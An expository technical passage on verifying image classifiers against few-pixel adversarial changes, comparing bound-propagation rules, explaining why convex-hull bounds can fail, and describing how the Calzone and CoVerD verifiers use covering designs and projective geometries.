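The formula comes from using inclusion–exclusion to subtract the volume outside the cube. All points with non-negative distances that add up to at most t form a simplex of volume tⁿ/n!. The points where one particular distance exceeds 1 form a smaller simplex of the same shape, with t − 1 in place of t. Subtracting one of these for each pixel double-subtracts the points where two distances exceed 1, so the next term adds them back, and so on.

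With three pixels, t = 2 and values from −1 to 1, the box has a volume of 8. The polytope has a volume of 8 × 2³/6 = 10.67, larger than the box's because the polytope's corners extend outside the box. The hull has a volume of 8 × (2³ − 3 × 1³)/6 = 6.67. When the original is at the centre, the hull is the cube with its eight corners cut off, each with a volume of 1/6.

For colour images, the volume of the polytope is vol(D) · t³ⁿ · 6ⁿ / (3n)!. The formula for the hull is longer, but the two volumes approach each other in the same way as the number of pixels grows.

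### Why nearly equal volumes give different bounds

For images of realistic size, the hull and the polytope have almost exactly the same volume. With 784 pixels and t = 5, the polytope is larger by a fraction of only about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁴. The hull fills less than 10⁻¹³⁸² of the box, because the scaled distances in a random image from the box add up to about 392 on average and have a negligible chance of adding up to 5 or less. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen remark that the small excess suggests that the polytope may be a good substitute for the hull. But the polytope's bounds can be up to t times as far from f(x̄) as the hull's, and they may even be looser than the box's.

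The reason is that a linear function takes its extreme values at corners, and in high dimensions the corners contain almost none of the volume. The part of P where one pixel exceeds its range has the shape of a simplex whose sides are (t − 1)/t times as long as those of the full simplex. For t = 5, its sides are 80% as long, but its volume is only 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶, of the full simplex's volume. Even 784 such regions add almost nothing to the volume of the polytope, yet its bound comes from a corner of one of them, where a single pixel has moved five times as far as its range allows.

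Most of the polytope's volume is near images that no few-pixel attacker would produce. At a random point of the polytope for t = 5, the average scaled distance of a pixel is about 0.006, so every pixel has changed, but only slightly. The ℓ₀ ball has no volume when t is smaller than the number of pixels, because it is made of lower-dimensional pieces. Even so, every linear function has the same minimum and maximum over the ball as over the hull.

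### Which rule proves more

To compare the rules on real networks, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added top-t and t-times-top to GPUPoly, which already had the box rule. They used three networks and one image for each. For every block size from 1 to 200 pixels, they drew 500 random blocks. CoVerD, the verifier they wanted to improve, works with blocks of up to 200 pixels. For t from 1 to 6, they recorded how often each rule could prove that changing up to t pixels within a block leaves the label the same.

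The top-t rule's success rate was never lower than the box rule's and was often higher, especially for small budgets or large blocks. This is because the box rule adds up the contributions of the whole block whatever the budget, while the top-t rule adds only t of them. The box rule therefore gets worse as the block grows, and the gap between the two rules narrows as t increases.

The t-times-top rule did much worse than top-t for every budget t above 1, and worse even than the box rule for t above 4. To see how this can happen, suppose that in a block of 50 pixels, one pixel can lower a function by 1 and each of the other 49 can lower it by 0.05.

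| Budget t | Box | Polytope (t-times-top) | Hull (top-t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.45 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 6 | 3.45 | 6 | 1.25 |

Each number is the largest decrease that the rule allows. The polytope's figure rises by 1 with every extra pixel in the budget and overtakes the box's at t = 4, while the exact figure hardly changes. Ranking the relaxations by volume would give the opposite order. For 100 pixels and t = 5, the box has about 10⁸⁸ times the volume of the hull, while the polytope's volume exceeds the hull's by about two parts in a hundred million.

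Three images are a small sample, so the success rates may differ considerably on other images. For any one linear function, though, top-t always gives the tightest of the three bounds. It can still do worse than the others on a whole network, because a tighter range can switch the slope of a neuron's lower line between 0 and 1, and the new line may be worse for the margin. The experiments suggest that this rarely outweighs the benefit of tighter ranges.

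The comparison also covers only blocks of at most 200 pixels. When any pixel in the image may change, the top-t rule alone rarely proves robustness.

### Cost and implementation on a GPU

Like the box rule, the top-t rule takes time proportional to the number of pixels, or to the number of channel values in a colour image. The verifier can go through the contributions once, keeping the t lowest found so far, instead of sorting them all. Speed matters because the verifier repeats this step for every hidden neuron, and CoVerD sometimes calls GPUPoly a million times.

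GPUPoly divides the work among many parallel threads on a graphics processor. Under the box rule, each thread takes some of the pixels, computes the smaller of wᵢaᵢ and wᵢbᵢ for each, and adds up the results. The threads then combine their sums in pairs. For example, 256 sums become 128, then 64, and after eight rounds a single total. The threads exchange these sums through shared memory, which is fast but small.

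For the t-times-top rule, each thread adds up the values wᵢx̄ᵢ and records the lowest contribution among its pixels. When two threads combine their results, they add the sums and keep the lower of the two contributions. Storing this extra number doubles the shared memory needed.

For the top-t rule, each thread keeps a list of its t lowest contributions. Suppose t = 2, and one thread has the contributions −3, −1.4 and −0.2 while another has −11.55, −0.5 and 0. The first passes on −3 and −1.4, the second passes on −11.55 and −0.5, and the combined list is −11.55 and −3. No thread discards a number that belongs in the final list, because each of the t lowest contributions overall is also among the t lowest in its own thread. Combining two lists takes time proportional to t, while the box rule needs only a single addition.

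Storing all these numbers in double precision (8 bytes each) would multiply the shared memory by t + 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen therefore store the contributions in single precision (4 bytes each). If the sum stays in double precision, a thread then needs 32 bytes instead of 56 for t = 6.

Single precision keeps about seven significant digits. Near a contribution of −11.55, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart, so rounding affects a proof only if the margin's bound is very close to zero. The program must still round each minimum contribution down and each maximum contribution up when it stores them, to keep the bound sound.

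In the reported measurements on the random blocks, the top-t rule added no significant running time and was sometimes faster than the box rule. This may be because its tighter ranges leave fewer unstable neurons for the verifier to enclose.

The exact rule therefore takes almost no computation compared with the rest of the propagation, so there is little reason to use the polytope instead. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that an existing method can bound networks tightly over simplex-shaped input sets and could handle P exactly. That method does not currently allow the set to be cut off at the edge of a box, which the hull requires.

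## What a bound over the convex hull cannot prove

The top-t rule gives the exact minimum of a linear function over the ℓ₀ ball, but a network's margin is not linear. Linear bound propagation over the whole ball can therefore fail to verify a robust network, and a better concretisation rule would not help because this one is already exact. Some of the looseness comes from the linear bounds on each ReLU, as it does for a box. The rest arises because the ball is not convex. Any proof from these bounds that the network labels every image in the ball correctly must also hold for every weighted average of those images, and the network may mislabel one of those averages.

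### A robust network that the bounds cannot verify

Take an image with two black pixels, whose values y₁ and y₂ can rise to 1, and let t = 1. Suppose the margin is

m = 0.25 − y₁ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂).

If y₁ is the larger value, the ReLU returns y₁ − y₂ and the margin is 0.25 − y₂. If y₂ is larger, the ReLU returns 0 and the margin is 0.25 − y₁. Either way, m = 0.25 − min(y₁, y₂).

An attacker who changes one pixel leaves the other at 0, so the smaller of the two values is always 0 and the margin is always 0.25. But the convex hull of the ball is the triangle where y₁ + y₂ is at most 1, and it contains (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is −0.25.

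For bound propagation, the neuron's input y₁ − y₂ ranges from −1 to 1 over the ball, so the neuron is unstable. Its output has a positive coefficient in the margin, so the verifier replaces it with a lower line of slope α:

m ≥ 0.25 − (1 − α)y₁ − αy₂.

When the attacker can change one pixel, the top-t rule subtracts the larger of the two coefficients. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give a bound of −0.75. α-CROWN could find the best slope, ½, which gives −0.25.

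Splitting on the neuron does not help either. In the case y₁ ≥ y₂, the margin is exactly 0.25 − y₂, and the verifier can use the condition by subtracting β(y₁ − y₂), as β-CROWN does. This gives 0.25 − βy₁ − (1 − β)y₂, whose minimum over the ball is again −0.25 with the best β, and the other case gives the same bound. The network has only one neuron, so no further split is possible. Over a box, fixing every neuron would have left a linear problem with an exact answer.

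Considering each pixel separately shows that the margin is positive. If only the first pixel can change, then y₂ = 0, the neuron's input is never negative, and the margin is 0.25 − y₁ + y₁ = 0.25. If only the second can change, the neuron is inactive and the margin is also 0.25.

### Why a successful proof covers the whole hull

The same thing happens in networks of any size, because the soundness proof for the ball also works for its hull. Deng and colleagues base that proof on the fact that if every neuron's input at a given image lies within its computed range, then all the lines are valid at that image, and so is the final linear bound on the margin.

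The verifier computes every range from the extremes of linear functions over the ball, which are also their extremes over the hull. The induction over the layers therefore works for any image y in the hull, even one that an attacker cannot produce, just as it does for an image in the ball. Every neuron's input at y lies within its range, so the linear lower bound on the margin is also valid at y. The verifier reports the minimum of this bound over the hull.

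If that number is positive for every margin, the network gives y the original label, so a proof of robustness on the ball by this method also proves robustness on the hull. A single mislabelled average rules out any such proof, because the bound cannot be higher than the margin at that average. In the two-pixel example, no choice of slopes can give a bound above −0.25.

As Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen observe, propagation over the ball is the same computation as propagation over its hull. A verifier that works directly with the non-convex set therefore gains nothing over one that works with the hull. The same argument applies within each case when a verifier splits on neurons, and together the cases cover the hull. So a branch-and-bound verifier that is complete for boxes can be incomplete for the ℓ₀ ball if its only change is to use the top-t rule.

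For some attacks, the hull contains images that belong to another class. For example, if an attacker may rotate a picture of a 3, the average of two rotated versions can look like an 8. A good classifier should label that average an 8, so a single pass of linear bounds over the whole set cannot prove that the label stays 3.

This is less of a concern when the budget t is small. For t = 5, the changes in any image in the hull add up to at most five full pixel changes, often spread thinly over many pixels, and a person would normally still see the same digit. A network that mislabels such an image has a real weakness, because such faint changes should not affect its output, but a few-pixel attacker cannot exploit it. But for t = 20 and a mostly black image, the hull includes images in which 40 black pixels have turned mid-grey, which might be enough to draw a faint new stroke.

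### What escapes the argument

The argument holds only if every neuron's range is computed by minimising and maximising linear functions over the ball, and every linear bound is valid over its neuron's whole range. A method that violates either condition can prove robustness on the ball without proving it on the hull.

One way around this limit is to compute some of the intermediate ranges exactly. Suppose a network computes h = y₁ − ReLU(y₁ − y₂), passes h through a second ReLU, and has the margin 0.25 − ReLU(h). This is the two-pixel example again, because h equals min(y₁, y₂) and is never negative. The usual procedure gives h a range of −0.5 to 0.5 at best, and the margin bound again stays at or below −0.25. But h is 0 for every image in the ball, which a verifier could establish by trying the two pixels separately or by using a MILP solver. It would then treat the second neuron as inactive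 and report the correct bound of 0.25. The proof would not cover the point (0.5, 0.5), where h is outside the range the verifier used.

Computing each neuron's range over the ball instead of the hull can help only from the second layer on, since the inputs to first-layer neurons are linear in the network's input and have the same range over both sets. It also takes a lot of computation, because finding the exact range of a deep neuron over the ball is as hard as finding the exact smallest margin, and a network has thousands of neurons.

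Another way is to use lines that are valid only on the ball. In the two-pixel example, ReLU(y₁ − y₂) equals y₁ for every image an attacker can make. If only the first pixel changes, y₂ is 0 and the ReLU returns y₁. If only the second changes, y₁ is 0 and the ReLU returns 0. The verifier can therefore use y₁ as the lower line, which gives m ≥ 0.25 − y₁ + y₁ = 0.25 without any splitting. The line is not a valid lower bound at (0.5, 0.5), which is outside the ball, because the ReLU returns 0 there and the line gives 0.5. CROWN and DeepPoly cannot produce this line, because their lines depend only on the neuron's total input y₁ − y₂ and not on the separate pixels.

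A MILP solver avoids the problem by requiring each pixel's switch to be fully on or off, which excludes the averages. The verifiers that scale best for few-pixel attacks instead divide the ball into smaller sets of possible changes, whose hulls contain fewer of these averages.

### Two separate losses

The bound that the verifier computes is at most the smallest margin on the hull, which is at most the smallest margin on the ball. The gap between the two margins comes from replacing the ball with its convex hull. The gap between the hull's margin and the computed bound comes from relaxing the ReLUs, and the barrier that Salman and colleagues describe concerns only this second gap. Better slopes and the tighter inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues can reduce the second gap but not the first.

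The second loss can be large even when the first is zero. Take 100 mid-grey pixels, t = 1, and the margin

m = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − ½) − ReLU(x₂ − ½) − … − ReLU(x₁₀₀ − ½).

An attacker can brighten only one pixel, which activates one neuron and lowers the margin by at most 0.5, so the smallest margin on the ball is 0.5. The smallest margin on the hull is also 0.5, because each neuron's output is at most half its pixel's scaled distance, and the distances add up to at most 1.

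Each neuron's input ranges from −½ to ½, so its upper line is xᵢ/2. At the original image this line equals 0.25, but the neuron outputs 0. The errors of the 100 neurons add up to 25, and after one more pixel change the verifier's bound on the margin is −24.25. Choosing better slopes for the lower lines makes no difference, because the bound uses only upper lines.

Each neuron's range comes from changing a different pixel. No image in the ball moves more than one of the 100 neurons, but the bound includes the error from all of them. Fixing which pixel changes would remove the error from the other 99, since they would then be constant.

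| Example | Smallest margin on the ball | On the hull | Computed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, slope 0 or 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Two pixels, slope ½ | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 100 grey pixels | 0.5 | 0.5 | −24.25 |

In a network with one hidden layer, the loss from convexity depends on the signs of the neurons' coefficients in the margin. A neuron with a positive coefficient adds a convex function of the pixels, which can be lower between the images in the ball than at any of them, as in the two-pixel example. If all the coefficients are negative, the margin is concave, so it takes its minimum over the hull at a corner. Every corner is an image the attacker can make, so the minimum over the hull equals the minimum over the ball. Trained networks generally have coefficients of both signs, and both losses can occur.

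### One changed pixel on real networks

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen measured how often the whole-ball bound succeeds in the easiest case, where the attacker may change any one pixel. For each of eight networks, they took the first 100 test images, kept those the network classified correctly, and ran GPUPoly with the top-t rule once over the entire ball. They used results from Calzone, a complete verifier that preceded CoVerD, to determine how many of the images were robust. The neuron counts in the table come from Deng and colleagues, who used the same networks.

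| Network | Neurons | Robust images | Proved by one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,000 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 3,604 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,504 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 34,688 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 3,604 | 75 | 0 |
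| Fashion-MNIST, medium convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,504 | 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarially trained | 4,852 | 61 | 0 |

The method works well on the fully connected network, verifies between about 40% and 60% of the robust images on three convolutional networks, and verifies none on the other four. A single pass is least needed for one-pixel attacks, since a verifier can check the pixels one by one. Allowing more pixels to change widens the ranges further, so the single pass is even less likely to succeed where it would save the most work.

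Deng and colleagues attribute the loose bounds on the large MNIST network to its size and depth, since each layer of relaxed neurons adds error. For CIFAR-10, they point out that changing one pixel lets an attacker set three values. But size cannot explain why the small adversarially trained architecture yields 57 proofs on MNIST and none on Fashion-MNIST, because it has the same number of neurons in both cases. Fashion-MNIST is harder to classify, so its margins may leave less room for error, though the experiment does not test this.

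Convolutional networks have a further disadvantage, because each neuron in their first layer computes a linear function of only a small patch of the image. Deng and colleagues note that when the attacker may choose pixels freely, the worst choice can do a large share of the damage to such a neuron that changing every pixel could do. If a neuron's input is a 4 × 4 patch and its weights are about equal in size, one pixel can cause a sixteenth of the largest possible change, compared with 1/784 for a similar neuron whose input is a whole MNIST image. As with the 100 grey pixels, a single changed pixel affects few of these neurons, but bound propagation gives every one of them a range wide enough for a change inside its own patch.

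The results do not show how much of the failure comes from the hull and how much from the ReLU lines. Searching the hull for misclassified points would give some indication. If the search found one for an unproved image, no choice of slopes for the ReLU lines could have proved that image robust in one pass. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen do not report such a search.

The results also don't show how much optimised slopes would help, because GPUPoly uses fixed slopes. The program auto_LiRPA can combine the top-t rule with α-CROWN, but it still bounds the whole ball as one problem. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA out of their comparison because it reported some images as robust even though they already had adversarial examples for those images. They traced the error to the program's assumption that all values lie between 0 and 1, not to the underlying method.

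### Tighter relaxations for simplex inputs

The loss in the 100-pixel example comes from upper lines that do not account for the pixels' shared budget. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) removes this loss for a single neuron when the input set is a simplex, the set of all non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. Many input sets take this form, including an ℓ₁ ball if each pixel gets two weights, one for moving up and one for moving down.

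For a neuron with weights wᵢ and bias b, the tightest convex region around its output has the ReLU itself as the lower limit and a single linear function as the upper limit:

ReLU(w·x + b) ≤ ReLU(b) + the sum of xᵢ(ReLU(wᵢ + b) − ReLU(b)).

The right-hand side averages the neuron's outputs at the corners of the simplex according to x. The inequality is valid because each point of a simplex is an average of the corners in exactly one way, and a convex function such as ReLU never exceeds the average of its corner values. It is also as tight as possible because the averages themselves belong to the hull. The usual upper line uses only the neuron's lowest and highest inputs, and this bound improves on it more as the variance of the weights grows.

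In the 100-pixel example, neuron i outputs 0.5 at the corner where pixel i is white and 0 at every other corner. Its new upper limit is therefore half the weight of that corner. The weights add up to at most 1, so the outputs add up to at most 0.5, and the verifier gets the exact bound. In the two-pixel example, the new inequality holds on the whole simplex, including at (0.5, 0.5), so the bound stays at −0.25 or below.

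To use the inequality beyond the first layer, the verifier needs each layer's outputs to lie in a simplex as well. Singh and colleagues add up a layer's outputs and compute this sum at every corner of the input simplex. Because the sum is convex on that simplex, the largest result bounds it everywhere, and dividing the outputs by this bound places them in a new simplex. For the neurons ReLU(y₁ − y₂) and ReLU(y₂ − y₁), the sums at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 0, 1 and 1. The outputs therefore add up to at most 1, while their separate ranges would allow 2, so some of the information about the shared budget carries over to the next layer.

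Their verifier mixes the new upper line with the usual one and adjusts the mixture and the lower slopes by gradient ascent. Each step takes about twice as long as one CROWN computation. They compared it on ℓ₁ balls with the verifier that uses the usual lines, giving both about 0.04 seconds per image. Most of the networks had been trained on adversarial examples for ℓ₁ changes.

| Network | ℓ₁ radius | Correct under attack | Verified, usual lines | Verified, with simplex lines |
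|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 0.35 | 98.2% | 31.0% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 0.5 | 73.5% | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.5 | 77.0% | 17.9% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, ordinary training | 0.5 | 73.3% | 13.5% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 0.5 | 69.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |

The gains are substantial, but more than half of the MNIST images remain unverified. A commercial solver that found the best possible bound from the same inequalities verified 45.2% of them, taking more than a minute per image, so better optimisation could add little. An ℓ₁ ball is already convex, so taking its hull does not loosen the bound in these tests. Unless the attack missed many adversarial examples, nearly all the remaining gap comes from the ReLU relaxation. This suggests that the relaxation may also account for much of the failure in the one-pixel tests, although the networks and input sets differ.

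Singh and colleagues also verified a classifier that identifies a dish from a photograph and a recipe, against an attacker who may replace the recipe with any text. The network averages the embeddings of the words, so every text is a point in a simplex with one corner per word in the vocabulary. On one network that kept 84.7% accuracy under attack, the share of verified cases rose from 17.9% to 42.2%.

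The method can handle the scaled ℓ₁ polytope P exactly, because P is a simplex stretched by a factor of t. When t = 1, P equals the hull of the ball, so the method should apply without changes to one-pixel attacks on grey images, with two weights per pixel. A colour pixel would need eight weights, one for each combination of lowest and highest channel values.

For larger budgets, the method does not yet handle the hull because it cannot restrict P to the box. The obstacle is that a point in D ∩ P can be an average of corners in several ways. With two black pixels and t = 2, the hull is the whole square, and (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and also between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The neuron ReLU(y₁ + y₂ − 1) outputs 1 at (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. Its outputs average 0.5 over the first pair and 0 over the second, so no single linear function matches all four corners.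 The tightest upper bound here needs two inequalities, that the output is at most y₁ and at most y₂. With more pixels, the number of inequalities can grow exponentially, as it does for the boxes of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues.

A verifier could keep the single inequality by using P without the box, but then its bounds at the input would be as loose as those of the t-times-top rule. FocusBranch and CoVerD with the top-t rule both keep the ordinary ReLU lines and split the ball instead.

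## Covering all pixel sets with larger blocks

If no change to a block of 60 pixels alters a classifier's label, then no change to any four of those pixels does either, so one proof for the block covers all 487,635 sets of four pixels within it. Calzone (2023) relies on this observation. Its developers believe it is the first sound and complete verifier for few-pixel attacks. Calzone lets every pixel in a block take any value in its range and holds the rest of the image constant. These images form a box, so Calzone can use GPUPoly to bound the margins.

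The box also contains images in which all 60 pixels have changed, which the attacker cannot make. Larger blocks add more of these images, which makes the proof more likely to fail, but covering all pixel sets takes many more blocks if they are smaller.

### Covering designs

The blocks must form a covering design. *New constructions for covering designs* (Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik, 1995) defines a (v, k, t) covering design as a collection of blocks, each containing k of v elements, such that every set of t elements lies inside at least one block. Here, v is the number of pixels in the image and t is the maximum number the attacker can change. Attacks that change fewer than t pixels are also covered, because any smaller set of pixels is part of a set of t.

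For seven pixels and t = 2, there are 21 pairs to cover. The Fano plane does it with seven blocks of three pixels:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Each block contains three pairs, and 7 × 3 = 21, so every pair is in exactly one block. A covering without any overlap is called a Steiner system, and no covering with the same block size can have fewer blocks. If a verifier can prove all seven blocks, it needs seven checks instead of 21.

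We can also find the minimum of seven blocks by counting. Pixel 1 must share a block with each of the other six pixels. Each block that contains pixel 1 has room for two others, so pixel 1 must be in at least three blocks. The same is true of all seven pixels, so together they appear at least 21 times. Each block holds three pixels, so there must be at least seven blocks.

The argument works for any covering design. Let N(v, k, t) be the smallest possible number of blocks. If we take the blocks that contain a given pixel and remove that pixel from them, they must still cover every set of t − 1 of the other pixels. There are therefore at least N(v − 1, k − 1, t − 1) of them. Adding this up over all v pixels counts each block k times, so

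N(v, k, t) ≥ (v/k) · N(v − 1, k − 1, t − 1).

Repeating the step and rounding up each time gives the Schönheim bound:

N(v, k, t) ≥ ⌈ v/k · ⌈ (v − 1)/(k − 1) · … ⌈ (v − t + 1)/(k − t + 1) ⌉ … ⌉ ⌉.

With t = 4 and blocks of 60 pixels, the rounded numbers for an MNIST image are, from the inside out, 14, 189, 2,509 and 32,785. Any such covering therefore has at least 32,785 blocks, while there are 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of four pixels.

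Coverings close to the bound are hard to find. Gordon and colleagues describe a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the block containing the most uncovered sets, but its time and memory grow as vᵏ, which makes it impractical for blocks of 60 pixels. Their tables stop at 32 elements and blocks of 16. For t = 2, mathematicians know the exact minimum when v is at most 13/4 times k, according to *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010), but v is about 13 times k in the MNIST example. Shapira and colleagues found that Calzone's coverings contained 4.04 times as many blocks as the Schönheim bound for t = 4 and 8.44 times as many for t = 5.

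### How Calzone chooses and refines blocks

Calzone plans its work separately for each image, because the block size that GPUPoly can handle depends on both the network and the image. It proceeds as follows:

1. For each block size up to 99 pixels, it draws 400 random blocks and runs GPUPoly on them. It records the share of blocks that GPUPoly proves and the average time per check.
2. It uses these figures to choose the size of the first blocks and, for every size that might fail, the size of the blocks that will replace a failed one.
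3. It covers the image with blocks of the chosen size and runs GPUPoly on each.
4. When a block fails, it covers that block with smaller ones and puts them on a stack of blocks to check.
5. When a block of exactly t pixels fails, it passes the block to a MILP solver.

The planning step uses dynamic programming, which works out the best choice for small blocks before moving on to larger ones. Let s(k) be the share of blocks of size k that GPUPoly proves, and c(k) the time it takes to check one. In outline, the expected time to settle a block of size k is

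T(k) = c(k) + (1 − s(k)) · min over k′ of [ number of blocks of size k′ needed to cover k pixels × T(k′) ],

where k′ is at least t and smaller than k. For a block of t pixels, the second term is the chance of failure times the average time for a MILP call. Once it has T for every size, the planner multiplies each by the number of blocks of that size needed to cover the image, and picks the smallest product.

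The next table illustrates the choice for an MNIST image and t = 4. The block counts are Schönheim bounds. The success rates and the times for failed blocks are invented, and the totals assume 1,000 checks per second.

| Block size | Blocks | Proved at first attempt | Further time per failed block | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 178,262 | 99.5% | 0.1 s | 267 s |
| 60 | 32,785 | 97% | 0.15 s | 180 s |
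| 80 | 10,790 | 70% | 0.4 s | 1,306 s |

With 40-pixel blocks, the first round of checks takes most of the time. With 80-pixel blocks, that round takes 11 seconds, but settling the 3,237 failures takes more than 20 minutes.

Using blocks that are too large can take more checks than using no blocks. In the Fano example, if only {3,5,6} fails, the verifier replaces it with {3,5}, {3,6} and {5,6} and finishes after ten checks. If all seven blocks fail, it makes 28 checks, compared with 21 for checking the pairs directly.

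The plan relies on estimates from random blocks, but the pieces of a failed block are probably harder to prove than random blocks of the same size because they are more likely to contain the pixels that caused the failure. Poor estimates can slow the search without affecting the correctness of its answer.

### Why the search is sound and complete

Suppose an image in the ℓ₀ ball differs from the original in some set S of at most t pixels. The first covering has a block that contains S. If GPUPoly verifies that block, the network classifies the image correctly. If GPUPoly fails, the smaller blocks that replace it cover all its sets of t pixels, so one of them contains S. This continues until GPUPoly or the MILP solver verifies a block containing S. When no blocks remain, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

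Completeness also requires the search to end. Each replacement is smaller than the block it replaces, so after a finite number of steps the verifier either proves a block or reaches one with t pixels. The box for a t-pixel block contains only images that the attacker can make, so the MILP solver either proves that they all keep the label or returns a real adversarial example.

A mislabelled image in a larger block doesn't prove that the network is vulnerable, because it may need more than t changes. Calzone therefore splits any block that fails. For example, the earlier network with the margin 0.25 − min(y₁, y₂) is robust for t = 1, but the block {1,2} fails because the margin is −0.75 when both pixels are white. The blocks {1} and {2} both succeed, so Calzone can prove this network robust even though bounds over the whole ball could not.

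Another approach is to give the whole problem to a MILP solver, with a binary variable for every pixel and every neuron. In a comparison by Calzone's developers, a verifier of this kind already failed to scale at t = 3. Calzone handled budgets of up to five pixels, usually within minutes, although its hardest five-pixel cases took hours. It scales better mainly because it uses the exact solver only on small problems, in which just t pixels can change and many neurons keep the same state throughout the box.

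### Blocks cut from projective geometries

Calzone's coverings had several times more blocks than the Schönheim bound, so better coverings could save a lot of time. CoVerD (2024) gets them from projective geometries. The smallest two-dimensional one is the Fano plane. Its points can be written as the numbers 1 to 7 in binary, from 001 to 111, and each block consists of the numbers whose digits satisfy one linear equation modulo 2. For example, the block {2,4,6} contains the numbers whose last digit is 0, and {3,4,7} contains those whose last two digits are equal.

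Larger geometries use more digits, and arithmetic with q different values instead of two, where q is a power of a prime. A point is a list of m + 1 digits that are not all 0, and two lists count as the same point if one is a multiple of the other. A block is the set of points that satisfy a single linear equation with no constant term. The formulas that Gordon and colleagues give for these coverings are

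number of points = number of blocks = (qᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1),

points in each block = (qᵐ − 1)/(q − 1).

Every set of m points lies in some block, because finding the block means solving m conditions, one for each point, in m + 1 coefficients, and such a system always has a nonzero solution. Setting m = t therefore gives a covering for budget t. With m = 4 and q = 13, the geometry has 30,941 points and the same number of blocks, each containing 2,380 points. No covering with these parameters has fewer blocks.

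However, no such geometry has exactly 784 points. Gordon and colleagues therefore choose as many points as they need at random and delete the rest from the blocks. Every set of t chosen points is still inside a block, but the blocks differ in size. They discard blocks with fewer than t points, add points to the other small ones, and break up the large ones until all have the same size. *Asymptotically optimal covering designs* proves that the number of blocks in coverings made this way approaches the smallest possible as the number of points grows, with k and t fixed.

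A robustness verifier does not need blocks of equal size. Adding pixels to a short block makes it harder to verify, and splitting a long one creates extra blocks that may be unnecessary. CoVerD therefore stops after deleting the unused points and discarding the blocks that are too small. Shapira and colleagues call the result a covering verification design. If GPUPoly cannot verify a block in this design, CoVerD refines the block as Calzone does.

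The table shows some coverings this method gives for an MNIST image and t = 4. The spread is the standard deviation of the block size. The last column gives the Schönheim bound for blocks that all have the average size, rounded to a whole number.

| q | Blocks | Average block size | Spread | Schönheim bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,681 | 98.0 | 8.4 | 4,784 |
| 9 | 7,381 | 87.1 | 8.3 | 7,552 |
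| 13 | 30,941 | 60.3 | 7.4 | 32,785 |
| 16 | 69,905 | 49.0 | 6.7 | 73,872 |

All four coverings have fewer blocks than the bound. Shapira and colleagues report that CoVerD's coverings also have fewer, by 8% for t = 4 and 15% for t = 5. This is consistent with the theorem because the Schönheim bound applies to coverings in which every block has exactly k elements. Varying the block sizes helps because the number of sets inside a block grows much faster than the block. Two blocks of 60 pixels contain a total of 975,270 sets of four pixels. A block of 50 and a block of 70 have the same average size but contain 1,147,195 sets, or 18% more.

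The largest blocks are the most likely to fail, so a covering with fewer blocks is not always quicker to verify. To choose well between coverings, CoVerD needs the number of blocks of each size that each covering will have.

### Predicting the block sizes

CoVerD has many coverings to choose from, since it can use different geometries and different random choices of points. Building them all just to count their blocks would take too much time and memory. Shapira and colleagues prove formulas for the mean and variance of the block size, so that CoVerD can predict the distribution without building the covering. Suppose a geometry has V points and blocks of K points, and n of the points stand for pixels. Counting the blocks that will later be discarded as well, the mean and variance are

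μ = nK/V,

σ² = μ(1 − K/V)(V − n)/(V − 1).

These formulas follow from the symmetry of the geometry. Every point lies in the same fraction of the blocks, K/V, so a block contains nK/V of the n pixels on average. The fraction of blocks containing a given pair of points is also the same for every pair, and summing it over all pairs of pixels gives the average number of pixel pairs per block. A block with s pixels contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs, so the two averages together determine the average of s² and hence the variance of s.

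The mean and variance of the block sizes do not depend on which points we keep, although the exact sizes can. If we keep pixels 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the Fano plane, the blocks become {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,4} and {3,4}, plus three single-pixel blocks that we can discard. If we keep 2, 3, 4 and 5 instead, we get six pairs and an empty block. The mean is 12/7 and the variance is 24/49 in both cases, but the first covering needs four checks and the second needs six. With thousands of blocks of about 60 pixels, the mean and variance are a much better guide to the distribution of sizes.

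CoVerD estimates each candidate's total verification time from the predicted sizes and the sampled success rates and times. It then picks the candidate with the lowest estimate.

Even the chosen covering can be too large to keep in memory. For t = 5 and q = 13, the geometry has 402,234 blocks of 30,941 points each, or more than 12 billion entries before any points are deleted. Shapira and colleagues mention an example that would take 124 GB. CoVerD instead constructs each block when it needs it. A linear equation with t + 1 coefficients describes each block completely, so CoVerD can recover the block by testing which of the 784 chosen points satisfy the equation. Different graphics processors can also work on different blocks at the same time.

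CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5, though it was slower in some cases. Comparing both verifiers' coverings with the Schönheim bound suggests that CoVerD needs about 4.4 times fewer blocks for t = 4 and 9.9 times fewer for t = 5. The speedups are smaller than these reductions. Both verifiers also spend time on sampling, refining failed blocks and MILP calls, and a better first covering does not necessarily reduce that time.

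Shapira and colleagues also report completing six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes. But in later six-pixel tests on one adversarially trained MNIST network, CoVerD timed out after five hours on three of the nine correctly classified images, in each of three attempts.

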